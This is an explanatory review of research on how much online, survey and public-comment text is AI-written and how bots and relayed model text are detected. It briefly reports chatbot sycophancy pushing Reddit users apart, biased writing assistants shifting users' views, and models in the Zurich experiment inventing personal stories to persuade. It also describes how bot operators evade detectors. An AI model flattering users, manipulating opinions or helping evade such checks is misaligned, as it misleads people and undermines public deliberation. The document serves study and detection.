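An overall average like 18% depends heavily on where the extension's users spend their time. At GPTZero's rates, a sample split evenly between LinkedIn and Reddit would be 23.5% AI, but one with only a tenth of its posts from LinkedIn would be 8.7% AI. *AI Vision*, GPTZero's page advertising the extension, reports 14.4% for a different mix of platforms and generalizes this to "14.4% of the internet is AI". Rates for single platforms are more useful. Pangram and GPTZero both found much higher rates on LinkedIn than on Reddit, using different detectors and data from different users.

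Even the single-platform rates describe what certain people saw, which may differ from what everyone posted. A platform's algorithm selects the posts in a feed, and popular posts are more likely to reach someone with an extension. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes a software engineer in Manchester who never opens posts that his detector flags. LinkedIn might respond by showing him fewer of them, which would lower the measured rate. People annoyed by AI posts may also see the most of them, which would raise it. Both companies benefit commercially from high figures.

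The trend on LinkedIn is uncertain for similar reasons. According to Deccan Chronicle, GPTZero's figure rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, but the people using the extension may have changed in that time. The average from July to October was also 42%, which shows little sign of further growth. GPTZero nevertheless assumes that the earlier growth will continue, and projects that LinkedIn content could be nearly 100% AI-generated by 2031.

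*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), an older study of Reddit, avoided the problem of self-selected users by collecting every post and comment in 51 large communities from January 2022 to December 2024. The researchers ran Fast-DetectGPT on the 9 million comments that had at least 250 tokens and counted only those with an estimated probability of at least 99% of being model-written. Model text was rare overall, but it reached 8.5% of comments in a forum for teenagers in February 2023, and 6.3% in a science question forum and 7.7% in a men's fashion forum in July 2023. It never exceeded 1.3% in the main politics forum, and there was very little in forums on suicide and mental health.

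La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who want to argue about politics prefer to use their own words, and that teenagers adopted chatbots early. The second explanation is questionable because the rates in the teenagers' forum were high throughout the study, which began almost eleven months before ChatGPT's release. Some of those flags may be false positives. The detector also probably missed a lot of real model text because its cut-off was strict. The results are useful for comparing communities in those years but can't be combined with the 2026 figures to measure growth.

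### Newspapers and parliaments

According to a summary by Visokay and colleagues, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found detectable AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. These articles were mostly in small local papers. The pattern is similar on the web, where small sites contain more model text than prominent ones.

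The comparison of detectors suggests that the total is fairly reliable, even though the labels on individual articles are not. GPTZero rejected 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI, but it also flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human. If those samples were typical, GPTZero would have flagged about 78% of the 9% of articles that Pangram labelled AI, and 2% of the other 91%. The total would be 8.9%, almost the same as Pangram's, but about a fifth of GPTZero's flags would be on articles that Pangram had labelled human.

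Politicians also submit model text under their own names. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written statements to the UK Parliament and motions by members of Sweden's parliament. They trained a classifier for each country on 1,400 texts from before 2021 and 1,400 model-written counterparts. They made each counterpart by having a model summarise a real text and write a new one from the summary, which is close to how a politician might use a chatbot. They ran the classifiers on about 4,200 British and 13,600 Swedish texts from 2021 to April 2026.

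In both parliaments, undisclosed model text increased steadily from 2022. Texts from 2021 and most of 2022 were used to check for false positives. The classifiers were trained on texts written entirely by models, so they may miss a speech that a model only polished. They also can't show whether the politician or an aide used the model. Disclosure is mostly voluntary. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents, but politicians rarely do.

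### The estimates side by side

| Study | Texts | Detector and what counts | Date of texts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages with at least 500 characters | Open Pangram and Binoculars; written or edited by AI; corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | 10,000 English web pages | Open Pangram, score of 0.2 or more; uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |
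| Pew Research Center | Dated pages in that sample published since ChatGPT | As above | November 2022 to July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | Pangram v3; AI-generated or AI-assisted; uncorrected | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Average of three detectors; mainly AI; uncorrected | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Spero | 1 million social media posts and comments of more than 50 words | Pangram 3.3; uncorrected | April to July 2026 | 14% |
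| Cui | Posts on five social media platforms | GPTZero, "AI" label; uncorrected | July to October 2026 | 18% |
| La Cava and colleagues | 9 million long Reddit comments | Fast-DetectGPT, 99% or more; uncorrected | 2022 to 2024 | At most 8.5% in any community and month |
| *AI use in American newspapers* | 186,000 newspaper articles | Pangram; any detected AI use | Summer 2025 | 9% |

Most of these studies used a Pangram detector, so their results could share its errors. Reassuringly, Graphite found similar trends with three detectors from three different companies.

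### Tests of six feared effects

Dolezal and colleagues surveyed 853 American adults about six possible harms of AI-written text to the web, and a majority believed in each one. The most common belief, held by 83%, was that distinct writing styles are giving way to a uniform voice. People who rarely used AI were more likely to believe in the harms than regular users.

They then tested each belief on their 33 monthly samples of new pages. For each month, they calculated how much of the text was AI-written and measured one sign of the feared effect. A correlation near 1 would mean the two rose together. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real relationship. They treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

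| Feared effect | Monthly measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less variety of ideas | How similar pages are in meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More cheerful tone | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| More false statements | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Longer text that contains less | How much the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
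| More uniform style | Three-character sequences that pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 |

There was evidence for the first two effects. Monthly correlations alone would be weak evidence, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the growth of AI text. Comparing pages directly strengthens the case, since AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). Subject matter could still explain some of this difference if companies use AI mostly for marketing pages, which are cheerful and alike whoever writes them.

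The other four tests found no significant relationship, but this does not rule out an effect. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.34 to count as significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about 0.5, as strong as the one for ideas. The measure of style was also crude. It compared which three-character sequences appeared near the start of each page, so it could easily miss the formulaic structures that experienced readers recognise.

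The accuracy result is somewhat more informative because the correlation was the opposite of what people feared. A model extracted up to five factual claims per page, and 50 hired annotators looked for evidence for or against them. This method checks only claims that people can verify in a few minutes, so it would not catch a planning objection that describes flood risk accurately but misrepresents the resident's concerns.

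### How much of it people chose to post

None of these studies directly measures how much model text a real person chose to post. A page could be flagged because the owner of the dog-walking service pasted in a chatbot's description of the business, because a marketing agency supplied the description, or because software generated the page along with thousands of others. The 24% for the web includes all three, as well as pages that people wrote and a model edited. The share of relayed text must be lower, but the data can't show by how much.

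LinkedIn provides the best clue to whether people or bots are posting AI-written text. Its members usually post under their own names, with their employer and career on display, so bots are a less likely explanation there than on an anonymous site. Spero concludes that people are very willing to let AI speak for them in professional settings tied to their real identity, and less so on casual, anonymous platforms. LinkedIn also makes it easy, with a button formerly called "Write with AI" and now called "Enhance post". Spero says a LinkedIn executive used AI to generate the announcement that the platform would show AI-generated posts to fewer people.

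This is good evidence, but not proof, that much of LinkedIn's model text comes from real people. Some profiles are fake, and some real members use tools that write and publish comments automatically, which might help explain why LinkedIn comments are as likely to be AI-written as posts of the same length. Reddit's low rate may also have causes other than anonymity, such as moderators deleting AI posts and replies being short enough to write without help. LinkedIn could answer part of the question by checking its own records for how often members press the button and then post the result.

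## Telling a person who pastes model text from an automated account

One LinkedIn member may paste in a comment from a chatbot while another runs software that writes and publishes comments all day, and their comments can be identical. To tell the two members apart, an investigator has to examine their accounts as well as the text. Bot detectors use five kinds of signal, and pasted chatbot text affects some of them much more than others.

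| Signal | Typical sign of a bot | When a person relays model text |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Templates, links, hashtags, repeated phrases | Misleading, because the prose can look machine-made |
| Posting times | Very fast or round-the-clock posting | Mostly reliable, though a chatbot lets a person post long texts quickly |
| Account history | New account, few followers, empty profile | Still reliable |
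| Network links | Followers that are mostly suspicious accounts | Still reliable |
| Coordination | Many accounts posting the same thing at once | Partly misleading, because strangers can get similar text from the same chatbot |

Judging an account by its prose can go wrong in two ways. A moderator who takes a shift to smoother prose as proof of a bot would ban a retired engineer who has posted twice a week for eight years and now runs every comment through ChatGPT. A filter trained on old spam will probably miss an automated account that posts varied, well-written replies without links or hashtags. Even the pre-ChatGPT bots in Katyal's test often got past a text classifier.

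Similar wording has also become weaker evidence of coordination, because neighbours who separately use the same chatbot may send letters that look like copies, and one person with fifty accounts can have a model word every post differently.

### How much account history can show

In Katyal's June 2026 study of 2,432 Twitter accounts, 1,045 of them bots, a classifier using account history far outperformed one using text. The history classifier used 24 features, including the account's age, daily posting rate, ratio of accounts followed to followers, profile completeness and number of digits in the username. The text classifier used 12 features of the biography and a single post, such as length and number of links.

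Katyal trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every account had been tested once. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5. The forest reached 0.977 using history alone, 0.830 using text alone, and 0.981 using both.

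To imitate a bot operator with a language model, Katyal removed surplus links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters from the bots' posts. On a separate set of test accounts, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal replaced the bots' text measurements with typical human values, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history classifier's AUC could not change from 0.981 because neither change affected anything it measures.

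The study probably overstates how well account history would work today. People labelled the accounts by reviewing their profiles, so the labels may partly reflect the same details that the classifier used. The human accounts were also unusually prominent. About 46% had Twitter's verified badge, which X has sold since late 2022. A typical human account had roughly 10,000 followers, compared with fewer than 200 for a typical bot, so an ordinary person who joined last month looks more like the study's bots than its humans.

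Bots made up 43% of the test accounts, which also makes the classifiers look more reliable than they would be where bots are rarer. If bots made up 5% of 10,000 accounts and the history classifier had the same error rates as in the test, it would correctly flag about 441 bots and wrongly flag about 320 people, so 42% of its flags would be wrong. With the text classifier, 78% would be wrong.

### Networks and sudden changes

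Graph-based methods also examine an account's neighbours. A typical one starts with a numerical description of each account, then repeatedly blends in the descriptions of connected accounts. After a few rounds, a convincing profile whose followers are all new and empty will look suspicious. A good model-written biography doesn't make established users follow the account. Katyal reports that such methods do better than classifiers that use only profile data, when data on who follows whom is available. The platform has that data for every account, but an outside investigator often doesn't.

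An operator can evade account-age checks by buying an old account with a believable history. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how a brand could use such an account to pose as a satisfied customer. Comparing an account's recent posts with its older ones may help detect this. Katyal gives the example of six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messaging, but does not test a method for finding such changes.

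A style-change method would make the same comparison using the writing alone. It might catch the bought account, because the new owner probably writes differently from the old one. But it would also flag the retired engineer for starting to use ChatGPT. If the engineer's topics, contacts and posting hours stayed the same, the most likely explanation is that the same person has a new writing tool. Style change is therefore best used to decide which accounts to look at, and the other signals to explain the change.

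### Accounts that alternate between a person and a model

The hardest accounts to classify are those that a person and a model take turns running. Their history and contacts are real, and the owner can pass any test for a human. Averages can also hide the automated posts. Suppose a detector scores the owner's posts at 0.1 and the model's at 0.9, and the model writes a fifth of the posts. The account's average score is 0.26, so it would pass as human under a cut-off of 0.5.

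Scoring each post separately for signs of AI-written text would reveal two groups of posts in a partly automated account, but it would also reveal two groups if the owner pasted a fifth of the posts from a chatbot. Timing is the best remaining clue. If the high-scoring posts appear within seconds of the comments they answer, or at hours when the owner never posts, software probably published them. If software drafts the posts and the owner approves each one with a click, the timing may look human too, and it isn't obvious whether to call the account a bot or a person.

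Researchers can't easily measure how often detectors misclassify these accounts. Katyal knew of no public collection of confirmed, manually labelled bots that use language models, and a collection of mixed accounts would be even harder to label.

### What Reddit and LinkedIn check

Reddit's human verification targets automation. PPC Land (2026) reports that in March Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an "[App]" label for permitted bots and said the site would ask some suspicious accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. Possible triggers include unusually rapid posting, according to TechSpot. The simplest check is a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action. Passing this check suggests that somebody was present, but one person could pass it for several accounts. Reddit also said it was exploring proof-of-personhood services and would use government ID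 only where the law required it.

Huffman described AI-assisted writing as "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and left communities to set their own rules. Someone who pastes in model text should therefore pass verification, as Reddit intends. Their prose could still get them flagged if other users call them a bot, because Reddit treats such comments as one sign of automation. One user who feared false flags said she had lost an Instagram account that way and couldn't recover it, even after sending in videos of herself.

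Checks that look for rapid posting can also miss influential AI-written posts. Spero points out that Reddit posts that start discussions are much rarer than replies but reach more people, so an account can have a large effect without posting often. In July Reddit announced spam filters built on language models, which it says prevent an average of 23 million views of spam a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Reddit mesterséges intelligenciával veszi fel a harcot… a mesterséges intelligencia ellen* (2026). These filters can examine what a post says, but they target spam, which is not the same as AI-written text.

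LinkedIn's downranking mainly targets low-quality posts. PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote* explains that the policy, announced in May 2026, leaves generic posts up but stops them from spreading beyond the author's immediate network. LinkedIn's Laura Lorenzetti wrote, "It's OK to use AI to help you write". But TechRadar reports that LinkedIn also targets signs of AI wording, such as "it's not X, it's Y", which blurs the line between judging quality and judging authorship. The policy could therefore reduce the readership of people who naturally write that way and miss dull model-written posts that avoid the phrase.

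In July LinkedIn added a button labelled "Seems like AI slop" and said it would replace its AI rewriting tool with a proofreader. Separately, LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

More than a million people clicked the button in two weeks, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). LinkedIn also said that views of posts it classified as slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks. GPTZero found no clear fall in AI-written posts there, but the two findings are compatible because LinkedIn's figure covers only posts that its own system classifies as slop, and many AI-written posts may not qualify.

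Substack readers can run a Pangram detector on a post to estimate how much AI contributed to it, but they can't tell from the estimate whether software runs the account.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Some Reddit communities restrict AI text. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and the rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting such comments in an experiment on persuasion. The researchers posted more than 1,700 of them, according to Nana Bianca's *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*. They used 13 accounts, including one posing as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

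News reports called the accounts bots. The researchers rejected the word, saying a team member had reviewed and posted every comment. If so, a check for automation would have correctly found a person behind each account, but that person was not the one described in the comments and may not have held the views in them.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. Their unpublished draft claimed that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) questioned the comparison, because the models could invent personal stories while honest human debaters could not. The result might show only that made-up experiences are persuasive, whoever writes them. The comparison would have been fairer if the models had been forbidden to invent experiences, or if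 the people had been free to invent them too.

The ethical dispute was mainly about consent. The researchers argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's existing discussions, without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. That is a strong reply if the aim is to learn whether AI can write persuasive arguments, but old discussions can't show how people react to AI in a live debate. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

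Social Media Today reported that, after the scandal, Huffman promised to check that users were human. A basic check would not stop a researcher who posts each comment by hand. Limiting each person to one account would at least make it harder to run 13 accounts.

### The Russian and Iranian operations

Covert political campaigns can also put real people between the organisers and the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that ran a research center in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

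The Russian center hired local people who apparently didn't know who controlled it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the center published seemed to be these people's own research, not AI text. The operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators creating campaign material with its models. They could have used another company's model without OpenAI seeing it.

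A bot detector could therefore have been right about the center's staff and a text detector right about their articles, but an investigator who relied on both would still have missed the Russian operation.

The Iranian campaign is closer to the ordinary case of a person pasting model text. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors, then submitted the articles under seven false names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few views or replies.

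Across the campaigns it examined, OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. A story in a publication gets the benefit of its readers and reputation, which a new account lacks. Checking a contributor's identity is therefore at least as important for an editor as checking the prose. OpenAI could see that the operators wrote mainly in Persian and seemed to connect from Iran, but an editor would have only the pitch and the article.

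### Which questions to ask first

An investigator should start with whether there is a person, because an automated account has no opinion of its own to report.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Is there a person? | Posting times, account history and network links; a human check or a live conversation |
| Does the person hold the view? | Earlier posts, answers to follow-up questions, and whether the claimed identity is real |
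| Who wrote the words? | Drafts, a watermark, the provider's logs or a detector score; the person's own account |
| Are the accounts coordinated? | Linked accounts, matching activity over time, shared funding or instructions |

The person's view comes before the wording because it usually matters more, as in the planning dispute. Even a perfect text detector could not show whether the resident really worries about flooding.

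The question of coordination comes last because answering it requires evidence from several accounts, but it still matters when the first three questions have good answers. The staff in Latin America were real people who did their research in good faith and apparently wrote much of it themselves. To discover the operation, an investigator would have had to find out who hired them. Coordination can also be legitimate, as when neighbours openly organise a letter-writing campaign, so the investigator also has to ask whether the organisers hid their role.

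## Reading surveys, public comments and debates that contain model text

Pollsters and councils that receive thousands of responses can't investigate every sender. They count the responses and treat the total as a measure of what a group of people thinks. Model text can distort that measure in three ways. Software fills in some responses on behalf of no real respondent. Some real people submit words, and perhaps views, that came from a model. And some honest people answer differently because they suspect that AI is involved.

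Rilla and colleagues call all of this "LLM pollution" and divide it into full delegation, partial mediation and spillover. In an example of spillover, the least obvious form, a player in an online cooperation game who suspects that their partner is a chatbot may trust the partner less, even if the partner is human. Rilla and colleagues also cite research in which brief use of a model reduced the variety of people's ideas and made their later work without it worse. They rely on early anecdotes and related experiments, though, so the size of the effect in a typical survey is unknown.

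### How many people use a model to answer

The early figures come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The best-known estimate is that 33% to 46% of workers used a model for a summarizing job in 2023. Rilla and colleagues cite another study in which up to 24% of workers used a model after the researchers explicitly asked them not to. Both figures probably overstate use in ordinary surveys, where most questions need only a click.

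Most newer figures come from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research. For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific participants and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds said they had never used a model to help with open-ended questions, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often. The most common reason for using one was needing help to express their thoughts.

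*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke data rather than self-reports. In three Prolific studies with a total of 928 participants between May and July 2025, about 9% pasted their answers or pressed far too few keys to have typed them. This figure includes text from sources other than AI and misses anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. It is compatible with the survey, because a third of people could have used a model at some point while only a tenth use one in any given study.

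The same study estimates that this much undetected cheating could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the number of participants needed by up to 30%. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect 10% smaller needs 1/0.9², or about 1.23, times as many participants, which is consistent with the study's upper estimate of 30%.

Rilla and colleagues report a much higher figure from a pilot study, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. A model had obviously written some of the answers, but a person might also copy a question to translate it. When the researchers blocked pasting and added bot checks in the main study, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Several participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

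### Whether software is answering surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a synthetic respondent, a program that takes surveys while posing as a person of a given age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Its answers were also consistent with each other. For example, the average monthly rent it reported rose from $591 when it posed as people in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 for those in the highest. It could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it, and it could shift a poll's results when instructed to. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

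The study shows what software can do, but not how often anyone does it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who uses a model for help, a person who gives an agent a survey link, and an agent that keeps its own account on a survey panel with no person involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey, and that to stay on a good panel it would also need a believable identity, device and history over many surveys. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. The argument is still a good one for panels that keep such records, but it doesn't apply to an open survey link on a council's website.

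Studies of how common agents are disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Even the Mechanical Turk responses were probably from old-fashioned scripted bots, because their quality was poor. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

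The result depends on a detection tool that Prolific built. In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check these figures because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. The test is also weak evidence of how well the tool catches agents designed to avoid it.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports far higher numbers. On seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent, correcting for a 2.4% false positive rate would put the true shares at about 4% to 40%. But people at home may be less attentive than people in a laboratory, so their false positive rate could be higher and the true shares lower. Both studies found large differences between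 platforms, so a single figure for all online surveys would be almost meaningless.

Unusual data alone are weak evidence that AI agents produced them. Researchers suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because the response times showed unusual patterns, but they later acknowledged in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that these patterns could not establish that bots were present.

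### How false answers shift a poll

Suppose the true level of support for a proposal is 50%. In an invented poll, 70% of the answers reflect that, but the other 30% come from models or from people who copied them, and these lean 70% in favour. The poll will read:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%

A larger sample makes this worse, because the pollster becomes more confident in the wrong number. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% range is about 53% to 59%, which already excludes the true figure. With 10,000, it is 55% to 57%.

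The error is the share of false answers multiplied by the gap between their average and the true average, here 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. With a 9% share the error would be 1.8 points, and with 1% it would be 0.2 points. A small share therefore matters mainly in a close contest, or when someone deliberately makes the false answers one-sided.

Someone who supports the proposal and asks a chatbot to tidy up their reasons still counts correctly as one supporter. The pollster's total is wrong only if the model changes which side people take, or answers for people who don't exist. But even when the total is right, model text is a problem for a researcher who studies people's reasons. Rilla and colleagues note that model answers vary less than human ones and tend towards Western, educated views, so they can hide real differences within a group.

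### The comments about gas heaters in California

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the comments came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

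It is not clear that AI wrote any of the comments. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI tools in this campaign. The concern that some of the supposed senders knew nothing about the comments is better supported. Agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three said they had no knowledge of it. Staff also found several messages from one CiviClick address that appeared to be from different people, and an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written.

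Three of the five people who replied disowned their comments, but five is a very small sample. Even if it were random, the true share of disowned comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It probably wasn't random, since someone surprised by a letter in their name may be more likely to reply. The agency drew no definitive conclusion.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an obvious interest in saying so. The board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and about 250 people joined the meeting. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have mattered.

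A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where staff at the local air agency recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by one year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters opposing the rule. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, although the council didn't say what the money was for. Takemura writes that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not sent the comments.

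### Whether officials can tell, and whether AI is the problem

In 2020, political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether US state legislators treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. They had students write letters for and against policies on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and used those letters to train the language model GPT-3 to write more. They sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 legislators, about half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Response rates differed by only 2% overall and not at all on three of the issues, the researchers write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

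In the experiment, AI letters got about as many replies as human-written ones, but that doesn't necessarily mean officials failed to recognise them. An office may send a standard reply to any letter, whatever staff think of it. The experiment also took place two years before ChatGPT was released. Models now write much better letters, but officials have more reason to be suspicious.

If a model words each letter in a campaign differently, an official may mistake the campaign for 5,000 people who each thought about the issue separately. Form letters are easy to recognise, so an official can group 5,000 identical letters and record that 5,000 people signed the same text. Defenders of AI-assisted campaigns can fairly reply that organised letters are not new. Advocacy groups have long given supporters form letters to sign, and companies have long paid for campaigns that imitate public anger. Politicians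 also use speechwriters, though Suvanto and colleagues warn that a model's text may not reflect what the politician meant.

There is also a strong case for letting people use AI to write their own letters. In *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says AI helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request information, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud. The committee proposed amendments that protect a person's right to use AI for their own participation.

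The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency. People may use AI to take part themselves if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". This line is sensible because it depends on whether a real person took part, not on who chose the words.

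The law has two gaps. The ban applies only to AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not cover the Southern California comments, even if people never agreed to send them. The law also lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools that the state's AI Transparency Act requires, but that Act doesn't cover text.

### Why 10,000 comments can be worth 99

Comments that share a source, such as the same chatbot, contain less information than the same number of independent comments, even when every sender is real and willing. Statisticians use a correlation, ρ, to measure how much the comments resemble one another. It is 0 if the comments are independent and 1 if they are all copies.

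For n comments with the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where σ² is the variance of a single comment. With m independent comments it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent comments that would be equally informative:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.01. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, two comments would then agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference nobody would notice by reading them. But 10,000 comments would carry only as much information as 10,000/100.99, or about 99, independent ones.

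| Comments received | Equivalent independent comments | Margin of error if independent | Actual margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 1,000 | 91 | ±3 points | ±10 points |
| 10,000 | 99 | ±1 point | ±10 points |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | ±0.3 points | ±10 points |

The number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here, so comments beyond the first thousand add almost nothing. Form letters, newspapers and conversations between neighbours also make comments correlated, so the problem predates AI. A popular chatbot could make it worse by giving similar advice to people who have no other connection. The formula doesn't account for people choosing whether to comment, which is a separate reason not to treat a consultation as a poll.

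### Whether the model changes the writer's mind

Writing with a model may change the writer's opinion, as well as how accurately the text reports it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people argued the assistant's side more often than people who wrote alone, and in a survey afterwards their opinions were also closer to it.

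Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about other social issues. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. Similar arguments shown as ordinary text had less effect, so writing with the suggestions seems to matter as well as their content.

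The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided and asked for opinions soon after the writing task. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a biased assistant can change people's opinions, but weaker evidence about how much an ordinary chatbot does so or how long the change lasts. Answering an open-ended survey question with a chatbot's help could influence people's answers to later multiple-choice questions, so it is safer for pollsters to ask the multiple-choice questions first.

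AI-assisted writing can also give readers a wrong impression of the writer, even if the writer's opinion hasn't changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) deals with this problem.

### Political comments on Reddit

If models change what many people write, the effect might be visible in a large public debate. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal effects.

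To measure political slant, they counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress used more often in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal users moved 0.003 further left on a scale from −1 to 1, and comments by conservative users moved about 0.003 further right. Most comments are so close to the middle that this shift would put a median comment among the most extreme 30% on its side. The average toxicity score also fell slightly, by about 0.002 from 0.173.

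Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Replies that they labelled as model-assisted moved towards the position of the post being answered. People mostly talk to others on their own side, so more agreement would push the two sides apart.

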